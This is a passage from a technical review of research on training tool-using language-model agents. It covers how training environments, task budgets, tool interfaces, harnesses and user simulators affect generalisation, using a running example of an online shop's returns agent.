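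Training in two environments can also affect a third in ways that neither does alone. Training only in ALFWorld raised the BabyAI score from 67.0% to 72.9%, and training only in WebShop raised it to 79.2%, but training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it to 49.7%. The order also mattered, as training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6%, compared with 25.0% for the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI works better first because its feedback is more helpful. If so, this is another case where starting with the easier environment helps, but other explanations are possible and the result comes from a single pair of environments.

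In a comparison using all five environments, training on them one after another gave final scores broadly similar to training on one randomly mixed set, with more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA over the long sequences. The comparison covered only a few of the possible orders. Mixing looks like the safer default, because the developer doesn't have to find a good order and no environment drops out of training. Training in sequence makes sense when a new environment becomes available after the agent is trained, as long as the developer keeps testing the agent on the old ones.

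Training one model on a mixture of environments can lower its scores, and the size of the loss may depend on what the agent observes. Zhu and colleagues built text and image versions of the same environments. For each version, they compared one model trained on the mixture with separate models for each environment. The mixed model's average score was 1.3% lower in text (69.5 against 70.4) and 10.7% lower with images (43.2 against 48.4). Both versions had the same underlying rules, so the rules can't account for the larger loss with images. During training, the environments also pushed the model's parameters in more sharply conflicting directions in the image version.

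Many developers train agents on a broad range of tasks first, then on specialised ones. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, fine-tuned models first on trajectories from general tool use, then on trajectories from the target domains. They used more than 1,000 simulated domains, which they had built from over 30,000 tools. After each stage, the models performed better than they had before fine-tuning.

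Early SFT can help a model retain its performance on the tasks it covers during later RL, but can make performance on other tasks easier to lose. One of the starting models used by Liu and colleagues had been through SFT on WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory), but not Sokoban. After RL in WebShop, its ALFWorld score fell by 22%, compared with 58% for a model without that SFT. Its Sokoban score fell by 36%, while the other model's rose by 2%.

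### Adding more environments

If practice in one environment helps so little elsewhere, a developer might build hundreds of them. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *Agent-World*. Their agents searched the web for data on a theme, organised it into a database, wrote tools to read and change it, and tested those tools. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. As the number of training environments increased from 0 to 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978, the trained agents' average success in four test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with marked gains between 10 and 500 environments and smaller ones after that.

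In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked on a smaller scale, with 85 environments and 842 tools. They repeated the same training on random subsets of 50 and 75 environments. Scores on multi-turn tool use rose with the number of environments for all three model sizes. They report diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain from the second even if every environment helped equally.

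Diminishing returns are plausible all the same. Suppose that a proportion $p$ of environments contain some useful pattern, such as a tool that needs a code from an earlier call. If a developer picks $n$ environments at random, the chance that at least one contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a pattern occurs in 1% of environments, the chance that the training set includes it at least once is about 10% with 10 environments, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500, so adding more after that helps little. For a pattern found in one environment in a thousand, the chance is only 39% with 500 environments and 86% with 1,978. A curve that flattens after 500 can therefore mean that the agent has met the common patterns but not the rare ones. The formula counts a single appearance as enough, which is optimistic because a pattern can appear too rarely for the agent to learn it.

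Neither curve isolates the effect of the number of environments. The zero point in *Agent-World* matches the scores of the untrained model, Qwen3-8B, so the first step includes the effect of agent training itself. Dong and colleagues don't state whether the number of tasks stayed the same as they added environments. In *ENVFACTORY*, the smaller subsets presumably came with fewer trajectories too. More environments can mean more variety, more examples and longer training, any of which could raise the score.

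The gains were also uneven. In *Agent-World*, success on web search rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for about half of the average improvement across the four test domains. The improvement was far smaller on τ²-Bench's airline tasks, in which the agent deals with customers under a policy. A shop that needs better handling of returns would learn more from those results than from the web search results.

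Comparisons between projects suggest that the number of environments is a poor measure by itself. Xu and colleagues tested their 4-billion-parameter model against two others built on the same Qwen3 base. On multi-turn tool use, their model scored 48.5% with 85 environments, EnvScaler 45.0% with 191, and AWM 40.8% with 526. At 8 billion parameters, EnvScaler scored higher than their model, 51.9% to 49.0%. The projects also differ in their tasks and training methods, so these figures don't prove that fewer environments are better, but they make it hard to argue that the largest collection produces the best model.

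A smaller but more varied dataset can give better results than a larger one. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares RL on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with RL on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four kinds of exercise, which it treats as separate environments. The synthetic set gave better results in mathematics, which neither set targeted, and a higher pass@10 in programming (the share of problems solved by at least one of ten attempts). These gains may not be due to variety alone, because the more varied problems were also synthetic.

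Adding environments can make an agent worse. Zhu and colleagues assembled 200 image-based environments and found that performance fluctuated and sometimes fell as they trained on more of them. They kept total compute fixed, so the model practiced less in each environment as the number grew, and they acknowledge that it may not have trained fully on some of them. In unfamiliar multi-turn environments, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.5 before training and 8.3 after training on all 200.

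They did better by choosing 30. For each environment, they collected 40 trajectories and had GPT-5 break them down into abilities, such as identifying a target's position, which gave 72 core abilities in all. They then built up a set $S$, adding at each step the environment $e$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda_1 N(e,S)-\lambda_2 R(e,S)-\lambda_3 C(e,S).$$

Here $N$ measures the abilities that $e$ would add, $R$ is the similarity of $e$ to the closest environment already in the set, and $C$ is how strongly its training updates oppose those of an environment already chosen. The $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term. Thirty environments chosen this way were enough to cover all 72 abilities, and training on them raised the multi-turn score to 12.2. Thirty environments drawn evenly from human-made categories gave 7.1, so the smaller set size alone doesn't explain the gain.

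The penalty for conflict mattered most. Across single-turn and multi-turn tests in unfamiliar environments, training on the selected set improved on the untrained model by an average of 40.3%. The improvement was 25.3% without the penalty for similarity and 2.8% without the penalty for conflict. To measure conflict, the developer has to calculate training updates for every candidate environment, which takes extra computation. Text environments conflicted less in the same study, so the shop's developer may gain less from measuring it. Listing what each simulated shop requires the agent to do takes less computation, and would at least show whether the shops differ in more than their product names.

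## Dividing a data budget among tools, tasks and starting data

The growth curves for *Agent-World* and *ENVFACTORY* do not show whether a developer should build another simulated shop or write more tasks for the existing ones. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) kept the total number of tasks fixed and varied how they divided the tasks among environments. They also varied the data in each environment when the agent starts work. For example, exchanging a water bottle is harder when the customer has thirty orders on file, three of them for bottles, than when she has only one order.

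### How SynthAPI generates a task

Their generator, SynthAPI, builds "apps", each a set of related tools that share a database. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first writes an app's name, a description and a list of things a user can do in it, such as starting a return. It then uses these to write a schema, which defines the kinds of record the app stores, and finally the Python functions that the agent uses as tools to read or change those records. Szot and colleagues made 64 apps in eight categories, including shopping, finance and messaging. The median app has 144 tools, compared with 15 in τ-bench's shop.

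To make a task, SynthAPI picks a few entries from the app's list and has the model write a short instruction involving them. The model then writes a verifier, a starting database with the records the task needs, and a program that solves the task. It can also add batches of plausible but irrelevant records, called distractor data. SynthAPI keeps the task only if the verifier fails on the starting database and passes after the program has run. This removes tasks that are impossible or already complete, but the same model writes the verifier and the solution, so both could be based on the same misreading of the instruction.

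Four settings control the resulting dataset:

- $A$ is the number of apps.
- $T$ is the number of different instructions per app.
- $S$ is the number of starting databases for each instruction.
- $D$ is the number of batches of data in each database, including the batch the task needs.

The total number of tasks is $N = A \times T \times S$. Raising $D$ makes each database more cluttered without adding tasks.

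Szot and colleagues used SFT because RL at every setting would have been too expensive. GLM-5.2, a larger model, attempted each task up to four times, and they kept its first success as training data. They generated 458,752 tasks and trained 849 models on different selections from them, starting from Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They tested these models on four new SynthAPI apps and on AppWorld, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks with 457 tools. They combined the results into a score on which 0 is the untrained model's performance and 1 is the best result any trained model achieved.

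### Few apps for a small budget, many for a large one

For the 9B model, eight apps gave the best results with budgets of 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks up. The best number of starting databases per instruction also rose with the budget, from one below about 512 tasks to two between there and 4,096, and four above that. At large budgets, the most cluttered databases ($D=4$) gave much better results than the less cluttered ones.

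Szot and colleagues summarise these patterns in a formula, which they fitted separately for each model size:

$$\hat P = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A S D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

Here $\hat P$ is the predicted score and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first factor is the score the model would approach with an unlimited number of instructions per app, or its ceiling. Each doubling of the apps, the databases per instruction or the batches of data adds $c_A$ inside the brackets, which raises the ceiling. The second factor is the share of that ceiling the model reaches with $T$ instructions per app. The constants $b_0$, $b_T$ and $\nu$ set how quickly this share approaches 1.

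The coefficients for the 9B model are $c_0=-0.25$, $c_A=0.236$, $b_0=-0.41$, $b_T=0.495$ and $\nu=1.46$. With one database per instruction and $D=2$, they give these predicted scores:

| Total tasks | 8 apps | 16 apps | 32 apps | 64 apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 1,024 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 4,096 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 8,192 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

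When 512 tasks are divided among 64 apps, each app gets eight tasks, and the model reaches about 65% of its performance ceiling. When they are divided among eight apps, each app gets 64, and the model reaches about 90% of a lower ceiling. With 8,192 tasks, both models are close to their ceilings, so the one trained on 64 apps does better. Szot and colleagues suggest that concentrating on a few sets of tools and records brings larger gains at first. Even with 1,024 tasks per app, the median app had only 51% of its tools in use, so the later advantage of more apps can't be explained by the tasks having exhausted the existing ones.

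For the shop's developer, who has 1,000 tasks, the choice between 8 and 64 apps hardly matters. The predictions across that range differ by about 0.03, which is close to the formula's typical error. The generator keeps the categories balanced, so eight apps means one from each category, and these results don't support putting a small budget into eight nearly identical shops. The formula also leaves out the work of building an app. It counts a task in a new app the same as a task in an old one, although the new app needs its own schema and perhaps 144 working tools.

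To test the formula, Szot and colleagues fitted it to the three quarters of training runs that used the least computation, then predicted the scores of the rest. The mean error was 0.0285, compared with 0.1706 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. The simpler formula cannot explain differences between datasets of equal size, because it predicts the same score for all of them. The comparison is therefore good evidence that composition matters, but weaker evidence that this formula is the right one. The exponent $\nu$ ranges from 0.05 for the 27B model to 20 for the 2B model, which suggests that the formula is a flexible curve rather than a description of how agents learn.

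### Two ways to spend 32,768 tasks

Szot and colleagues also compared two datasets of 32,768 tasks. One had 32 apps, 1,024 instructions per app and one database per instruction. The other had 64 apps, 128 instructions per app and four databases per instruction, so it had twice as many apps but only a quarter as many different instructions (8,192). These are the success rates on AppWorld's two test sets:

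| Test set and model | Untrained | 32 × 1,024 × 1 | 64 × 128 × 4 | Difference between datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge, 4B | 14.7 | 38.4 | 45.0 | +6.6 |
| Challenge, 9B | 26.4 | 53.0 | 56.2 | +3.2 |
| Challenge, 27B | 61.5 | 73.8 | 74.1 | +0.3 |
| Normal, 4B | 47.5 | 39.3 | 47.0 | +7.7 |
| Normal, 9B | 45.4 | 56.5 | 58.2 | +1.7 |
| Normal, 27B | 81.8 | 78.6 | 81.0 | +2.4 |

The more varied dataset was better every time, but on the Challenge set its advantage shrank from 6.6 points for the smallest model to 0.3 for the largest, or about one task out of 417. It also shrank with model size on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, from 3.9 points to 1.9. On ASTRA-Bench, another assistant benchmark, it grew with size, from 1.2 points to 1.3 and then 2.0. On AppWorld's Normal set, the 4B and 27B models did worse after training on either dataset than before, so a better division of the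 budget didn't always improve on the starting model.

The two datasets also differed in the amount of distractor data, with $D$ set to 2 in the one with fewer apps and 4 in the more varied one. For the 9B model, the formula predicts a score of 0.75 for the dataset with fewer apps and 0.83 for the more varied one, but the second score would be 0.81 if $D$ had stayed at 2. More than a quarter of the predicted gain therefore comes from the added distractor data. For the 4B model, the predicted difference between the datasets is 0.05, about the same as the formula's mean error on that model's largest runs.

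A much larger dataset helped more than a better division of the same number of tasks. Training for up to four passes on all 458,752 tasks, 14 times as many, raised the 4B model's Challenge score from 45.0% to 66.4%. The larger set was also varied, so this result doesn't show that repetition alone would have worked.

The results also leave out users. SynthAPI's instructions are unambiguous and the agent never has to ask a question, so the shop's developer can't use the formula to decide how much of the budget to allocate to customers who change their minds. Szot and colleagues fitted the formula to data from one generator and warn that it may not hold for others. They found a similar switch in SimSAT, a different synthetic dataset, where training with 32 apps generally gave worse results than with 8 or 16 for up to 512 tasks, but better results than with 16 for 1,024 tasks. This supports the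 general pattern, though not the fitted coefficients.

### Calling the tools before writing the task

SynthAPI can test whether a task is solvable because it also creates the tools and the records. With real services, a developer who invents a question may not know whether the tools can answer it. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by calling the tools first and writing the question afterwards.

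They collected 373 working tools, some for general search and code execution and others for finance, biology, medicine and academic research. For each task, their program picks a topic, such as the drug erlotinib, along with 15 to 50 tools and a few sample questions to imitate. An agent investigates the topic with the tools, then a language model writes a question whose answer follows from the results. The agent investigates that question further and the model rewrites it, for three rounds in all. At least one sequence of calls must lead to the answer, because the agent has already made those calls, and a verifier can compare later attempts with the recorded answer. Recorded answers could go out of date when the tools query live services. The method produces questions to answer, rather than tasks that require changing records, so it would suit "which of my orders hasn't shipped?" better than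 the bottle exchange.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 48,000 of these tasks with SFT and then 3,200 with RL. Its average score on nine benchmarks with unfamiliar tasks rose by 22 points. For comparison, they made another SFT set of 48,000 trajectories with the same teacher model but only two tools, for searching and browsing the web. After SFT alone, the model trained on the varied set averaged 32.2, compared with 22.5 for the model trained on the two-tool set.

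They also compared variety with quantity, either widening the tools from one domain to four while keeping the dataset at 12,000 examples, or keeping the web-search tasks and increasing the number of examples from 12,000 to 48,000. The varied set gave better results across the benchmarks than the largest narrow set, and on most of them the gap widened as the narrow set grew. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because even the starting sets used different tools. Several of the benchmarks also cover finance or medicine, so some of the gain may come from adding domains that the benchmarks test. That gain would still be useful to a developer whose target distribution includes those domains.

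A third comparison separates new tools from new combinations of old ones. Starting with finance tools, Chen, Zhang and colleagues expanded the dataset from 12,000 to 48,000 examples in two ways. One method kept the finance tools and gave each task a different selection of them. The other drew the selections from a pool that grew to include tools from other domains. The number of distinct selections rose by a similar amount in both cases. Both methods helped, but the gains levelled off sooner with finance tools alone. For the shop, this suggests that offering the same 15 tools in hundreds of different subsets is a poor substitute for adding tools with new functions.

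The pattern held on average across all 24 orders in which the four domains can be added. The benefit from RL rose slightly with more domains, from 4.6 points with one to 5.6 with four, although the amount of training data also grew.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Quantity*, select related tools together, grouping them by the server through which a company publishes them. They repeatedly add the group that covers the most kinds of function not yet included. Suppose one group covers functions 1, 2 and 3, another covers 4, and a third covers 2 and 5. A developer with room for two groups would take the first and then either of the others, since each adds one new function. The generator also tracks which kinds of reasoning and combinations of tools are rare in the data so far, and steers new examples towards them.

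This method, called TDScaling, raised a 30B coding model's score on multi-turn tool use from 29.4% to 36.7% with only 500 examples, and to 40.4% with 5,000. Models trained on 5,000 examples from three competing datasets scored between 23.2% and 37.0%, and several of these datasets gave worse results with more examples. Because the datasets differ in more than variety, removing parts of TDScaling gives a cleaner comparison. With 500 examples, choosing tools without the grouping method lowered the score by 1.9 points, and removing the steering towards rare cases lowered it by 3.0.

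### Tool names and descriptions

A dataset can contain many tools but present each in only one way. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) tested a 7B agent that had learned to shop in WebShop with two actions, "search" and "click". Renaming them "find" and "press" cut its average reward from 78.9 to 5.5. During training, an agent that reads the tool descriptions and one that has memorised the names make the same calls and get the same reward, so training does not favour reading the descriptions.

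Agents fine-tuned on example trajectories seem especially prone to this. When Gu, Li and colleagues (*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, 2026) reworded the interface, much of the improvement from fine-tuning disappeared in several environments, although agents still performed well in some others. RL may help a little. In examples from Lv, Wu and colleagues (*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, 2026), an agent trained with SFT tended to keep calling a renamed tool by its old name, while one trained with RL sometimes switched to the new name.

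However, RL didn't prevent the problem in a more controlled test. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) turned ALFWorld's household actions into 13 tools, trained agents with them, then tested the agents after merging the tools into five. To move to a drawer, for example, an agent called `Go` before the merge and `ReceptacleControl` with "navigate_to" as an argument after it. With a minimal harness, which gave a one-line description of each tool, a 7B agent trained with a common RL method succeeded in 2.7% of tasks after the change, compared with 13.5% for the untrained model.

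Merging the tools did less harm when the harness described them better. Kim and colleagues used a different RL method to compare three harnesses, training and testing each agent with the same harness. The merged tools lowered success by 47.8 points with the minimal harness and by 45.2 with one that also listed the valid tools at each step. With the richest harness, success fell by only 17.3 points, from 86.9% to 69.6%. That harness added longer descriptions, including when each tool can be used and how it relates to the others, and stated what the agent was carrying. Since listing the valid tools made little difference by itself, the descriptions probably accounted for most of the improvement.

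The developer should write these descriptions before training. When Kim and colleagues trained a 7B agent with the minimal harness and switched to a richer one only for testing, the agent scored more than 20 points lower than one trained with the richer harness from the start. But writing the descriptions requires someone who knows the environment well, and a real shop may have no equivalent of the simulator's list of valid actions.

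Another option is to vary the interface during training. Tajdini and colleagues gave every tool a neutral name, such as "function_01", in both training and testing. They paired each training example with an altered version of its tool list, in which they changed the neutral names, shuffled the order and added a worse copy of every tool, such as a slower or outdated one. Because they had built both lists, they knew which tools corresponded. They could therefore penalise the model for choosing differently between equivalent lists, by adding this quantity to the training loss:

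$$\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $a$ is either one of the tools or the choice to call none, $p(a)$ is its probability with the altered list, and $q(a)$ is its probability with the original list. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The test used changes that training hadn't included, such as typing errors in the request and a cheaper tool that did the same job under a new name.

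| Average accuracy on the new changes | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, original names | 40.6% | 76.4% |
| RL with altered tool lists, neutral names | 54.2% | 79.7% |
| The same, with the added penalty | 56.1% | 80.7% |

Most of the improvement came without the penalty. On the 3B model, neutral names alone accounted for much of it, since switching to them only at test time raised the ordinary agent's accuracy to 49.5%. The same switch lowered the 4B model's accuracy to 73.4%. Results were less favourable in the longer conversations of τ²-Bench. The 4B agent trained with the penalty had a smaller drop in score when the interface changed, but the ordinary agent scored higher before and after the changes.

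The kind of variation also mattered. Tajdini and colleagues tried adding only one near-duplicate tool to each list, instead of adding a worse copy of every tool and shuffling the order. The 3B agent then learned to rely on position. It chose correctly 70.8% of the time when the right tool came first, but only 16.5% of the time when the more expensive equivalent came first. A developer who adds distractor tools but always puts them at the end risks teaching the same habit.

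### Requests and harnesses

While training its M2 model, the Chinese AI company MiniMax found that adding more tools wasn't enough to make the model generalize. According to *Aligning to What?* (2025), the developers first expected M2 to cope with unfamiliar tools if they kept increasing the number and variety in training. Benchmark scores rose, but performance fell sharply when they put the model in a different harness. They then began to vary five parts of the training trajectories: the tool information, the system prompt, the user's request, the environment and the tools' responses. The company reports that M2 did better than expected in unfamiliar harnesses but gives no figures, so readers can't tell how much each part contributed.

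Testing a model in one harness can hide this weakness. MiniMax calls the problem "scaffold binding" in its article on *M2.1*, a later model, and notes that harnesses manage conversation history differently. By February 2026, the company had an RL system that could train a model inside arbitrary harnesses, and its *Forge* (2026) reports that MiniMax used the system in making M2.5.

Mao, He and colleagues (2026), in *WEFT*, measured the benefit with the same set of tasks throughout. They first varied how the agent received the request. In one version it got a complete brief at the start, and in the other a simulated user revealed the requests one by one. They then added trajectories from two more harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes, to those from a simpler one called ReAct. These are the scores of a 35B model after training on each mixture:

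| Training data | Toolathlon-Verified | AutomationBench | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete brief, ReAct | 27.8 | 10.5 | 59.6 |
| Simulated user, ReAct | 19.4 | 4.7 | 57.5 |
| Both kinds of request, ReAct | 32.4 | 13.7 | 61.3 |
| Both, with OpenClaw added | 39.5 | 22.0 | 63.6 |
| Both, with OpenClaw and Hermes added | 46.0 | 26.5 | 64.0 |

The simulated-user data did worse than the complete briefs when used alone, but when Mao and colleagues combined the two, all three scores improved. A developer who tested each kind of data separately might have discarded the simulated-user data. The extra harnesses brought larger gains, averaging 9.7 points. The researchers report keeping the tasks fixed but don't report doing the same for the number of trajectories, so part of the improvement could come from having more examples. Each benchmark also used its own harness, and the added harnesses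 may have resembled the benchmarks' harnesses more closely. Running existing tasks in another harness is still an attractive option for the shop's developer when new tasks with reliable verifiers are hard to make.

Mao and colleagues also showed that repairing environments can help. They used a language model to judge whether each failed attempt was due to a mistake by the agent or a fault in the tools, task or verifier. After three rounds of repairs, the share of tool calls that returned errors in the selected training trajectories fell from 1.76% to 0.96%. With the same tasks and number of attempts, the three benchmark scores rose by 3.7 to 5.3 points. Some of the budget for new tasks might therefore be better spent on finding out why attempts at existing ones fail.

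### Requests that need no tool

Sometimes the agent shouldn't call a tool. A customer may ask which bottle is easier to clean, which the agent can answer from the product description already on screen. Another may ask the shop to repair a bicycle, which none of the agent's tools can do. Tajdini and colleagues cite research in which agents called an unsuitable tool because its arguments happened to fit the request. For instance, an agent might take the bicycle's model number from the customer's message and enter it into the product search.

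Automatically generated datasets can leave these cases out by design. SynthAPI's prompt specifies instructions that require an action and rules out questions that only need an answer. Its filter also rejects tasks that the verifier passes before the agent has done anything, so it discards any task whose correct outcome is an unchanged database. *DIVE* likewise begins every task with tool calls.

*WEFT* reports two measures from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use. "Relevance" is the share of cases with a suitable tool in which the model calls one, and "irrelevance" is the share of cases without a suitable tool in which it calls none. A model that never called a tool would score 0% on relevance and 100% on irrelevance.

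| Model | Relevance | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.3% | 77.2% |
| EnvScaler-8B | 93.8% | 74.6% |
| Agent-World-8B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Simulator-8B | 31.3% | 87.3% |
| WEFT-8B | 81.3% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.3% | 79.4% |
| WEFT-14B | 62.5% | 84.8% |

WEFT-8B called tools unnecessarily more often than Qwen3-8B, even though its overall leaderboard score was much higher. The 14B version made fewer calls than Qwen3-14B when no tool was suitable, but also when one was. Allowing for rounding, all the relevance scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the test has only 16 cases. If so, the drop from 81.3% to 62.5% represents three questions. Mao and colleagues also trained from Qwen's base models, so the table doesn't give a strict before-and-after comparison. The results still make it unlikely that training on more tools reliably teaches an agent when not to call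 them, since some models trained this way made fewer unnecessary calls than their Qwen counterparts and others made more.

None of these experiments shows how many no-tool cases a dataset needs. The shop's developer could make some by removing the tool that each solved task depends on, after checking that no other tool can do the job. The correct response would then be to tell the customer that the agent can't help with that request. The original tasks should stay in the dataset too, because an agent trained only on the altered ones could score well by refusing everything.

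## Representing users who are unclear, mistaken or changeable

So far, the customer with the glass water bottle has known what she wants and been able to say it. In practice, she may have forgotten her order number, or believe that the parcel hasn't shipped when it has already arrived. A developer can vary at least six things about her: what she knows, what she wants, what she is willing to share, her mood, the variety of language she uses, and how any of these change during the conversation. The agent's right next step often depends on them.

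| Part of user state | What the customer does (invented examples) | What the agent should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Says the order hasn't shipped, but it arrived yesterday | Correct her and apply the rules for delivered orders |
| Goal | Asks for "something that won't break" | Find out what she needs before changing anything |
| Willingness to share | Refuses to give her email address | Offer another way to identify her, and leave the account closed until she uses it |
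| Mood | Answers every question with "just fix it" | Ask as little as possible, but still get a clear yes to the price |
| Language variety | Asks to "prepone" the delivery, Indian English for bringing it forward | Look for an earlier date |
| Change over time | Agrees to the steel bottle, then decides to keep the glass one | Drop the exchange if it hasn't gone through yet |

Timing matters in the last example because the shop's policy allows only one change per order. If the customer changes her mind after the exchange, the agent has to explain why it can't reverse the exchange. An agent wouldn't learn to do this from a dataset in which customers always change their minds early.

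A user's mood or language variety usually doesn't change the correct final record, so a developer can keep the task and its verifier and change only how the user simulator talks. A new goal or an impossible request has a different correct outcome, so it needs a new verifier. To get one, the pipeline in *Trajectory2Task* (2026) first explores an environment to find valid sequences of tool calls, then turns them into tasks in which the user is ambiguous, changes their mind or asks for something the policy forbids. Seven leading models often failed on these tasks. Smaller models fine-tuned on successful attempts improved with all three kinds of user, and also with tools from unfamiliar domains. The improvement in unfamiliar domains suggests that some of the benefit came from general practice with tools.

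### How simulated users differ from people

Training can require many thousands of conversations, so developers usually have a language model play the user. Most of these models have been trained to be helpful and clear, so they tend to be more cooperative and easier to understand than many customers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference by replacing τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people. Three separate groups worked through the same 165 tasks, talking to the same agent. The researchers then compared the people's messages with those of 31 user simulators on communication style, the way users give information, how they deal with unclear points, and how they react to the agent's errors. For each feature, such as politeness, they compared the simulator's average $M$ with the human average $H$:

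$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026), people averaged 9.2 words per message and a standard simulator averaged 54.6, which gives a message-length similarity score of 29. Because the formula compares averages, a simulator could score 100 even if all its users wrote messages of the same length while the length of real customers' messages varied widely.

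| User | Style | Giving information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Difference in agent success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other groups of people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 0.140 |

For the last column, the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty and averaged the absolute differences between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users, so lower is better. GPT-4o's score was close to the difference between groups of people, even though its writing was very unlike theirs. A simulator can therefore make tasks about as hard as people do without sounding human, although the agent may be failing for different reasons.

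Simulators tended to give complete information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change approach quietly, while people were more likely to object. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Training a model to imitate users didn't guarantee realism either, as the table shows for UserLM-8B.

Simulated users also rated agents too highly. GPT-5.1 overrated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall quality by 18%. Rewarding an agent for pleasing such a user could reinforce conversations that real customers dislike.

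These comparisons are also limited because the 451 participants were paid to play customers from written instructions. A customer whose order is really missing may be more persistent or angrier.

### When simulation makes the agent look worse

Zhou and colleagues describe simulation as an "easy mode" that raises an agent's success rate above what it achieves with people, but the effect depends on the simulator. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested one GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench with different users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations with users simulated by three leading commercial models. Its success rate fell to about 48% when the users were simulated by two small Qwen3.5 models with no special training for the role. Perhaps the small models lost track of their instructions or left out details the agent needed,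 which would make them difficult for reasons that have little to do with how real users behave.

The direction of the error can also vary with the task. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Errors like these can cancel out. If a simulator overstates success by 10 points on half the tasks and understates it by 10 on the rest, its overall average will match the real one. This is a good reason to compare success rates separately at each level of difficulty, as Zhou and colleagues did.

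Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and that the gap grew with the speakers' age. Simulated users were least like the real users who spoke African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A simulator that matches the average customer may therefore not represent every group. Asking it to write in a dialect might not fix this, since the imitation could be wrong too. Developers need conversations with actual speakers, at least to check the imitation.

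### Training with more realistic users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the realism of simulated users affects what an assistant learns. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same RL method and the same language models as judges, changing only the user simulator. One copy was trained with a model prompted to play a user, and another with the same model after fine-tuning on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

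The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the prompted user to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user in 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of comparisons with the other trained assistant. The 95% confidence intervals for both of these are entirely above 50%.

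Making the prompted user more realistic without fine-tuning gave part of the benefit. On a benchmark built from real conversations, assistants trained with the prompted user beat the untrained assistant 55.4% of the time. This rose to 59.9% when each practice conversation opened with a real person's message, and to 61.3% when the prompt included a persona, such as an impatient user. With the fine-tuned user, it was 68.4%. Using a larger model for the prompted user made no significant difference, but using one for the fine-tuned user did.

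But none of these assistants used tools, and the two kinds of training produced no significant difference on the benchmark's mathematics or coding tasks. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on such tasks depends mostly on solving the problem. The bottle exchange is somewhere in between, because it has a correct final record but the agent has to learn from the customer what that record should be.

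Chopra and colleagues worked with customer-service agents. They kept τ²-bench's tasks and added instructions that changed how the simulated user communicated. One persona is a commuter typing with one hand on a crowded train, who sends fragments and holds back details. To produce such personas, a language model repeatedly rewrote a short program that generates them, guided by two scores. One was how often a classifier mistook the resulting conversations for human ones. The other measured coverage, based on 19 features of the user's messages, such as length and how much identifying information comes first. If $H$ is a set of real conversations and $F$ the simulated ones for a task, the coverage error is

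$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\min_{f\in F}\lVert h-f\rVert+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\min_{h\in H}\lVert f-h\rVert.$$

The first term is large when real users behave very differently from every simulated user, and the second is large when simulated users behave very differently from every real one. A developer with a few hundred real conversations could use the same measure to look for kinds of user missing from the simulation, but it would only detect differences in behaviour that the chosen features capture.

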